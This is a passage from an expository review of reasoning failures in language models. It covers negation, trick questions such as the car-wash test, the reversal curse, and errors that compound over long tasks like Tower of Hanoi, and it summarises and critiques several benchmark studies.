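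The high response rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because if "not" simply made a model less sure of everything, the lead of "frog" would also shrink and the pair would count as a response. The control, which used randomly chosen answer words, does not rule this out.

Disabling late attention is a more direct test. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let the last position attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no information about the question. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, though the gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, compared with the half expected from guessing between two candidates, so the shortcut explains only part of the failure.

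The shortcut seems to come from training. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training and then recovered.

### Suppressing "gas" or building "solid"

A model could handle "not a gas" by suppressing words connected with gas, or by constructing a new representation that promotes "solid". Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B by checking which words the middle attention layers promoted or suppressed. For "not gas", these layers promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". The researchers used another language model to judge whether the words fit. It matched promoted words to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words to the original concept in just over 30%. The researchers conclude that construction is the main mechanism.

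The comparison is biased towards construction, though, because an example counted if even one of the top ten words in any of nine layers matched, and far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "Asia".

Both papers find that information about "not" passes through the words it modifies and reaches the last position in the middle layers, where the model suppresses some answers and promotes others. They disagree about which answers it promotes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the promoted answer depends on the negated concept, whereas Yoon and colleagues find that the model favours an answer that hardly depends on the one to be excluded. The prompts may explain much of this difference, because "gas" has familiar opposites that a model can learn and Madrid has none.

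Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate shortcut that overrides the correction, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the correction itself being too weak or promoting the wrong city. Both explanations could be true, since either problem would leave "Madrid" with the highest score.

### When the everyday reading differs from the logical one

Some apparent errors with logical words come from ordinary usage. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must", with written reasoning turned off wherever the model allowed it. In one example, the premise was "Savir must be at the party", and the question was whether it is probable that Savir will be there.

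Some questions used a prefix for negation ("Is it incorrect that…?") and others used "not" ("Is it not correct that…?"). The two forms have the same literal meaning. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with "not".

Sonnet's score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the model must have consistently read the question in a way that the scoring counted as wrong. "Is it not correct that…?" usually invites agreement, like "Isn't it correct that…?", and Hasan and colleagues note the ambiguity. Under that reading, the right answers are reversed and Sonnet scores 82.5%, slightly better than with the prefix. Claude Opus 4.7 goes from 20.8% to 79.2%. For these models, the gap looks more like the result of a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question than a failure of logic.

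The ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors. Many of the smaller models leaned heavily towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions whose answer was "yes" and on those whose answer was "no". When the researchers left out the negated questions, the number rose only to 10.

World knowledge can also make a wrong answer reasonable. "Savir will probably come, and Ashwin will probably come, so probably both will come" is invalid. If each has a 60% chance of coming, independently of the other, the chance that both come is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this inference in 96% of cases, but it rejected a second version in only 56%. In that version, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation there. Presenting requires attending, so doing both is as likely as presenting.

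"If" and "some" can also mean one thing in logic and another in conversation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this invalid argument: anyone who wants to drive a car must have a licence; you don't want to drive a car; so you don't need a licence. The conclusion doesn't follow, because you might need one to drive a bus. But in conversation, people often use "if" to mean "only if". GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, accepted a similar argument about window shoppers even with worked examples in the prompt.

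"Some" can mean "some but not all", as in "Ann ate some of the biscuits", or "some and possibly all". Other quantifiers depend on context to different degrees. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives "all" a fixed definition (all circles are blue if the set of circles lies within the set of blue things), but defines "few" as fewer than some number that depends on the context. Anyone testing a model on these words therefore has to specify which meaning is intended.

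### Necessity, quantifiers and stated rules

Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, avoided this problem by stating the rules in the prompt. They kept an argument the same and changed one rule so that the correct answer flipped. Many of their arguments concern the order of "every" and "necessarily". In everyday terms:

- Premise: every current member of a club is certain to be insured next year.
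- Conclusion: it is certain that every member next year will be insured.

The step goes from $\forall x\,\Box P(x)$ to $\Box\,\forall x\,P(x)$, where □ means "necessarily" and ∀ means "every". Suppose the current members are Anna and Ben. If nobody new can join, next year's members can only be Anna, Ben or both, so the conclusion follows. If the only rule is that nobody can leave, Chloe might join without insurance, so the conclusion is false even though the premise is still true.

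A model got credit only if it answered correctly under both rules. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that ignored the rule and gave the same answer twice would score 0%. With reasoning mode off, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4%, GPT-5.6 Luna 21.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 65.0%. Sonnet lost many points by returning blank replies. It got 89.7% of pairs right when both answers were usable.

DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% with reasoning mode on and the same prompts. On a separate set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 18.2% to 63.7%. Andrieu and Sileo also found that reasoning could still go wrong by relying on a rule that was not in the prompt.

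### What being outvoted means for the structural claim

If one part of a model computes the effect of "not" and another part then overrides it, the architecture can represent negation. The error comes from the balance between the parts, which depends on the weights. Further training shifted that balance in Gemma 3 12B, so the failure isn't structural in the strict sense.

Stronger models can also follow much more complicated uses of "not". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of rules that contain loops, such as "Pump A is faulty if pump B is not" together with "Pump B is faulty if pump A is not". Whether pump A is faulty depends on which meaning of "not" the prompt specifies. The answer is "yes" if pump A only has to be faulty in one consistent solution, "no" if it has to be faulty in all of them, and "undetermined" under a third meaning.

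Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could write out their steps, answered every problem correctly under all four meanings in the test. Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the meaning, and often changed their answers when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. The main test used problems of one size, so it doesn't show how the two best models would do on larger ones.

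One of the weaker models, DeepSeek-R1 32B, also sometimes derived the right result but gave a different answer. On undetermined cases, 80% of its written derivations concluded "undefined", but only 26% ended by choosing the matching option. Part of this gap arose because the scoring missed some answers written in prose, but in other cases the model overrode its own conclusion.

The case for a lasting problem is stronger for reliability. As long as the associations of the surrounding words can weaken the effect of "not", a strong enough association could override it, and rewording a question can change whether that happens. But none of these experiments shows that such errors must persist. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of Bao and colleagues' problems but repeated the original answer to about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' simple questions. Testing both the model, with reasoning on and off, and human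 volunteers on those simple questions would show how much of that 40% is a failure to process "not".

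## Answering the familiar question instead of the one asked

When a question closely resembles a common one, a model can answer the common one instead, much as "the capital of Spain" can bring up "Madrid" even when the sentence contains "not". Training rewards predicting likely text, and if most questions of a certain form have the same answer, that answer is usually a good prediction. It becomes a bad one when a single detail reverses the solution, because the model then has to give that detail more weight than everything else in the question.

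### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to get to the car wash. For almost any other errand at that distance, walking is sensible.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times, asking it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. Grok 4.1 was right eight times with reasoning mode on and never with it off.

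Some right answers came from bad reasoning. In a preliminary trial, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. The other 28.5% of people made the same mistake as the models, though some of them may have clicked without thinking.

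The right instructions can reduce the error, at least for this one question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested each of several prompts 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%, so stating the goal helped more than extra facts did.

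In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 trials. But when the method was only one part of a longer prompt, like one a commercial product might use, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

### How distance outweighs the car

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly distance affects the answer in seven open-weight models, five Qwen and two GPT-OSS. They read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, so the models could not reason in writing first. The score, $s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$, is the lead of "walk" over "drive", the same kind of lead as in the experiments on users' suggestions.

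They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, in all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee-shop score. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, $\delta$:

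$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Six of the models favoured the answer "walk" for short distances so strongly that this shift wasn't enough to change their answer. They switched to "drive" only once the distance to the car wash reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B did output "drive" at short distances, but its curve had the same shape. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, and its average shift was −2.5, which gives about −1.6 for a car wash at that distance. It got the question right mainly because its coffee-shop score favoured walking only slightly.

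### Right answers that don't depend on the reason

A model could also get the car-wash question right by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, you have to drive to a car wash to wash your car, but you can walk there to buy a gift card. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry.

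Human raters checked that each edit changed which choice was better. The researchers then asked ten models each question seven times, with reasoning at its default setting. The table shows how often some of the models chose the cautious option.

| | Requirement applies (cautious option is right) | Requirement removed (cautious option is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
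| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Subtracting the second column from the first shows how much the requirement affects the choice. The result is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always picks the cautious option. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but scored 0.82, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.88) and the human raters (0.87). The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

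Telling models to think step by step barely changed this score in the four models tested (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1). Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal slightly worsened its score, because the model more often applied requirements that weren't there. Jo's experiments could not have detected this side effect, since they used only a question whose answer was "drive".

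### Other trick questions

*BrainBench* (March 2026) extends the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to google a fix for a broken internet connection or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode, did best of eight models, with an accuracy of 80.3%. It answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both had an accuracy of 39.7%. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three.

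Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 3.0 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's reasoning mode raised its score by 3.3. The standard versions could still write out some reasoning in their replies. The reasoning modes did worse in some categories. Claude's score fell 20 points on questions that depend on exactly what a word covers, and GPT-5.4's fell 27 on everyday physics. The paper attributes this to overthinking, but each category has only five questions, each run three times, so a 20-point drop is three answers out of 15 and could easily be chance.

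*BrainBench* also has no formal human baseline. It describes its questions as trivially easy for people, but given how people did on the car-wash question, that claim needs testing. There are three questions that no model ever answered correctly, and without human answers it's hard to tell whether the models or the questions are at fault.

SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, has a human baseline of 83.7%. But this comes from only nine people, and according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, they answered only some of the questions. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 41.7%, according to an older copy of the SimpleBench site. In Doroshenko's list of benchmark leaders, Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by June 2026, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 79.6%. The 1.8-point gap between Claude Fable and the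 human baseline means little with such a small human sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

Models can still score much lower on questions that researchers select for difficulty. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, at 8.8%. Models could write answers of any length. The researchers rewrote and selected the requests until a strong reasoning model failed on them, so these figures don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

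GLM-5.1 rejected 27.1% of the plans, helped with 28.6% without mentioning any problem, and identified the problem in another 44.0% but helped anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant facts separately from the original task, the models often answered correctly. As with "not", the information is often in the model but doesn't determine its answer.

### Rare answers are harder

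McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation for such errors in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. They argued that a model trained this way will do better when the question, the task or the correct answer is common in text, even if the task has an exact solution that doesn't depend on how common these are.

Their clearest test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a message takes the same steps whatever it says. Yet GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

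Suppose a model has partly decoded a message and is deciding between "cat" and "hat". The letters favour "hat" by 3 to 1, but "cat" is ten times as common in that position. If the model combines the two, the probability of the correct answer is:

$$P(\text{hat}) = \frac{3 \times 1}{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 10} \approx 23\%$$

If the model decodes the letters more carefully, so that they favour "hat" by 1,000 to 1, the probability of "hat" rises to $1000/1010 \approx 99\%$. Common answers therefore cause the most errors when a model has only weak evidence about the right one. This would explain why working step by step can reduce the effect without eliminating it.

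The same researchers tested an early version of o1 in 2024 and found roughly this pattern. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when answers and tasks were common, and it wrote a longer chain of thought when they were rare.

The account fits the car-wash question well, since "walk" is the common answer for a short trip. It fits less well with the unnecessary caution Li and colleagues found, where models chose the inconvenient option even though nothing required it. Models might have learned from trick questions that the obvious answer is often wrong, but the study's experiments don't test this.

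### Small changes to familiar problems

If models rely on familiar patterns, they should do worse when someone changes a familiar problem slightly. Three studies from 2024 found that they did:

- In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Most models did worse on the new versions even though they wrote out their steps, but GPT-4o's score barely changed. Irrelevant remarks did more damage. When a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total, including the reasoning model o1-mini.
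- *Alice in Wonderland*, by Nezhurina and colleagues, asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Most models of the time usually got this wrong, and for some of them accuracy changed greatly when only the numbers changed.
- *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Chen and colleagues, shuffled the premises of logic problems, which doesn't affect what follows from them. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in some cases. GPT-4 Turbo and other models did best when the premises came in the order in which a proof would use them.

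Current models do much better on tests of this kind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 easy questions about text and pictures. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On average, they got all four questions right in 85.8% of the groups, and the best of them did so in 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

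Most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8% comes from arithmetic rather than sensitivity to small changes. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four out of four in $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of groups. So the best models' results look more like occasional, scattered errors than the large swings of 2024. Weaker models did far worse, with one getting four out of four only 18.6% of the time.

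Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. Most of the remaining errors are therefore not cases of a model answering a more familiar question.

### Facts learned in one direction

Facts can also be familiar in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 and Llama models on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". Asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed to answer correctly. They assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

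GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Ordinary text mentions the celebrity first far more often, so this result alone could reflect GPT-4's training data. The invented people are a better test because the researchers controlled the order in which each fact was stated.

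The cause is that these models learn to predict text from left to right. When a model trains on "A is B", it sees A and adjusts its weights to make B more likely, which raises $P(B \mid A)$. It never practises predicting A from B, because B hasn't appeared yet when it predicts A. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the reverse probability:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

But to use this rule, the model would have to consider every possible A and find the one that makes B most likely. It could do some of this in writing, by listing composers and recalling what each one wrote, but this would work only if the list included the right composer.

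If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can answer the reversed question, because attention can find the title and retrieve the name next to it. They then don't need a link in their weights from the title to the name.

Song and colleagues class the reversal curse as a fundamental failure, but report that it does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a much larger transformer, with 8 billion weights, to restore hidden words anywhere in a text, and it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. The curse therefore comes from left-to-right training rather than the transformer itself.

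It can also be reduced without giving up left-to-right training. Song and colleagues describe several methods that add reversed or rearranged versions of sentences to the training data. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on models' ability to reverse statements in a prompt. A model wrote out what followed from its training documents, including the reversals, and this text was added to the training data. Gemini 1.5 Flash then did better on reversed questions.

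These methods work by showing the model a fact in both directions. The survey reports an argument that more ordinary text is less likely to help, because most facts appear rarely and many will appear in only one direction.

### What fixing an example proves

Developers can train a model on any failure that becomes well known. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala expected models to solve all his examples once they had been trained on them, but said this would be no evidence of whether they could become generally intelligent. He thought it mattered that all their earlier training had not been enough for such simple tasks.

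One of Sotala's examples was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, made illegal moves and lost track of pieces despite repeatedly checking its work. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 moved pieces diagonally. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how one might solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable search method that it hadn't used in its earlier attempt. Given the puzzle next, it wrote and ran a program that found the shortest solution, 15 moves.

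Sotala compared this kind of error to one of his own. During a power cut, he decided to pass the time with a video game before realizing that it needed electricity. He thought that models similarly apply a stock response without checking whether it fits, and that they would keep failing in new ways as developers fixed the old ones.

Commenters soon reported that o3 and o4-mini could solve the puzzle, and that o3, at least, did so by writing a search program. By Sotala's argument, success on a known example is not evidence against his claim, so the claim has to be tested some other way. One commenter proposed randomized tests, which generate new problems that cannot have been in the training data. The same commenter noted that earlier predictions about what language models could never do had often failed within months, and that nobody has a good way to tell how different a problem is from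 everything a model has read.

Sotala replied that his prediction was different, because he expected new failures rather than the survival of any particular one. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but he lowered that to 30% at most during the discussion. He had realized that a model could learn general habits, such as checking whether anything it had written contradicted an earlier statement.

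Li and colleagues came close to the test the commenter wanted, since they fixed their 100 pairs of questions before showing them to any model. The models usually chose correctly, which they could not have done by memorizing the answer to the car-wash question. They did worst on questions that, like the car-wash question, require an object to be in a particular place. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

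## Errors that build up over long chains of steps

A model that rarely makes a mistake on a short question can still fail on a long task, because each step is another chance for error. If errors are independent and the error rate is 0.1% per step, the model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. At 1% per step, the chance is about 0.004%.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in 2023 that this arithmetic makes any model that writes one token at a time unreliable. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability:

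$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the argument that errors compound with each token, but illustrates it with an error rate of 1% per token, which gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being right. The same reasoning underlies the view that language models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", which *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes to LeCun and others.

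If every token carried the same independent 1% risk of error, and a model never repaired an error, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would have almost no chance of being right. Yet reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of that length. So either the risk per token is far below 1%, or it is not the same and independent for every token, or models repair some of their errors.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* rejects the first premise. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine most tokens, so a model almost never gets them wrong, and the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens where the model makes a decision. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are safe. The answer is then right $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of the time. The argument still applies, but to the number of decisions rather than tokens,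 and a hard problem may need thousands of decisions.

Errors aren't always independent either. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that two models predicted the last digit of a product better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits than when the models had written those digits themselves, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. One suggested explanation is that wrong digits make further wrong digits a likely continuation.

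*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a simple formula, in which the error rate at step $t$ grows from a starting rate $\bar q$:

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

$c$ measures how much earlier errors raise the risk of later ones. With $\bar q = 0.1\%$ and $c = 0.01$, the error rate reaches about 2% by step 300. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. This kind of effect begins only after the first error, so it makes recovery harder but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run.

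LeCun's second premise is that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same assumption to derive a formal result about declining quality. The assumption can fail in a chain of thought, where a model can write a wrong step, detect a contradiction and redo the calculation. If a model repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. The assumption is more realistic when a program checks a final answer move by move, because a single illegal move makes the answer fail.

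### Puzzles of increasing size

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested transformers on long calculations, including multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by combining answers to smaller ones. They suggested that transformers lack the expressive power for such multi-step calculations, and argued formally that errors compound. The work predates reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Combining facts without written steps is a separate question that belongs to the theory of single forward passes.

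Two years later, a team at Apple tested reasoning models in a similar way. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as they grow:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
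- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models were o3-mini at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller Qwen model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They could reason in writing but could not use tools, and a program checked every move in their final answers. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1.

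The models without a reasoning mode did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to around zero for both kinds on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, even though most had plenty of their token allowance left.

Claude's written reasoning shows that models do correct some of their errors. On medium puzzles, Claude typically tried wrong solutions before finding the right one, but on large puzzles it often settled on an early wrong solution and never corrected it.

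Two other findings are harder to explain as a failure to find the solution. Giving the models a step-by-step procedure in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, didn't improve their accuracy on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first error before move 50.

That second result is also evidence against a constant error rate per move. If the rate were constant, a first error around move 50 would put it at about 2%, and Claude would solve the 31-move five-disk puzzle only $0.98^{31} \approx 53\%$ of the time. But it solved that puzzle almost every time, so the risk at each move evidently depends on the size of the whole puzzle.

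### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, that the models had run out of output tokens or cut their answers short to avoid running out. At about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. Thirteen disks would exceed that limit, at about 82,000. In one replication, a model stopped partway and gave as its reason "to avoid making this too long".

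The comment concedes that actual output limits can't explain most of the collapse, because the models had usually lost their accuracy before the puzzles reached nine disks. It argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much space they had. But in a revised version, which drops puzzles with more than twelve disks, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would make an answer incomplete, but it wouldn't produce an illegal move.

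Lawsen's other main objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original paper had marked models as failing impossible puzzles. The revised version keeps only smaller puzzles and reports that most models failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

The comment also tested whether several models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle. Accuracy was very high, though there were few trials. This shows that the models can state the procedure, a well-known textbook exercise. It doesn't test whether they can carry it out for thousands of moves, which the Apple experiments suggest was the difficulty.

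Some critics blamed the random sampling of tokens, since one badly chosen token can make a long answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues therefore made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token. It did slightly worse on Tower of Hanoi, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under random sampling.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, with ten trials per setting. To remove the limit on output, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the last position reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

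River Crossing gave the opposite result. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. A model can therefore fail at a short solution because it can't find the plan, even if it can produce a much longer one that is repetitive.

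Newer models also reach a limit, though it varies by puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level. GPT-5 Pro did not, but it solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the other models failed those from the third level on. The study counts an answer as a "collapse" if a program can't read it or the model doesn't finish within its token budget, so the objection about output limits applies here too.

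### A formula for noisy execution

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) proposed that errors on long, repetitive tasks come from small inaccuracies in attention. To add two numbers, for example, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step. But the exponential in the attention formula is always positive, so every other token also gets some weight. On a long input, these small contributions can add up.

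The extra weight shifts the vector from which the model predicts the next token. If the shift is small, the right token is still the closest match, and choosing it removes the error before the next step. The model writes a wrong token only if the shift exceeds some threshold $\tau$. In an example from Raju and Netrapalli's conference slides, a model asked for 9627541239 + 2928938366 answered 12556479065 instead of 12556479605, swapping two neighbouring digits.

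To turn this into a formula, the researchers considered the largest shift that occurs while a model writes an answer. They assumed that it has $q$ components $E_1,\dots,E_q$, one for each direction in which a plausible wrong token lies. Each component follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance $\sigma^2c^2$ that grows with the square of the task's length $c$. The accuracy $a$ is the probability that the shift stays below the threshold:

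$$a = P\big(E_1^2+\dots+E_q^2 < \tau^2\big) = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral partway. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, the noise level $r$ and the number of directions $q$. With $q = 2$ it reduces to:

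$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this curve, for $r = 0.0001$, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When noise accumulates from step to step, a model is almost perfect on short tasks but gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant error rate per step, which would cause failures even on short tasks, doesn't fit their data well.

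They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with written reasoning, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. The table shows the length $1/\sqrt r$, calculated from their fitted values. At this length, the formula gives an accuracy between about 55% and 75%, depending on $q$.

| Task | Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
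| Repeated multiply-and-add (steps) | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum (items) | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Addition (digits) | 16 | 16 | formula failed |
| Addition by a prescribed method (digits) | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The curve fitted well in nearly every case, including tasks for which the prompt included the procedure. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a method for working out each move from its number in binary, so the model did not have to find a plan. Two of the tasks, multiplication and choosing non-adjacent numbers, are of the kind that *Faith and Fate* used as evidence of limited expressive power.

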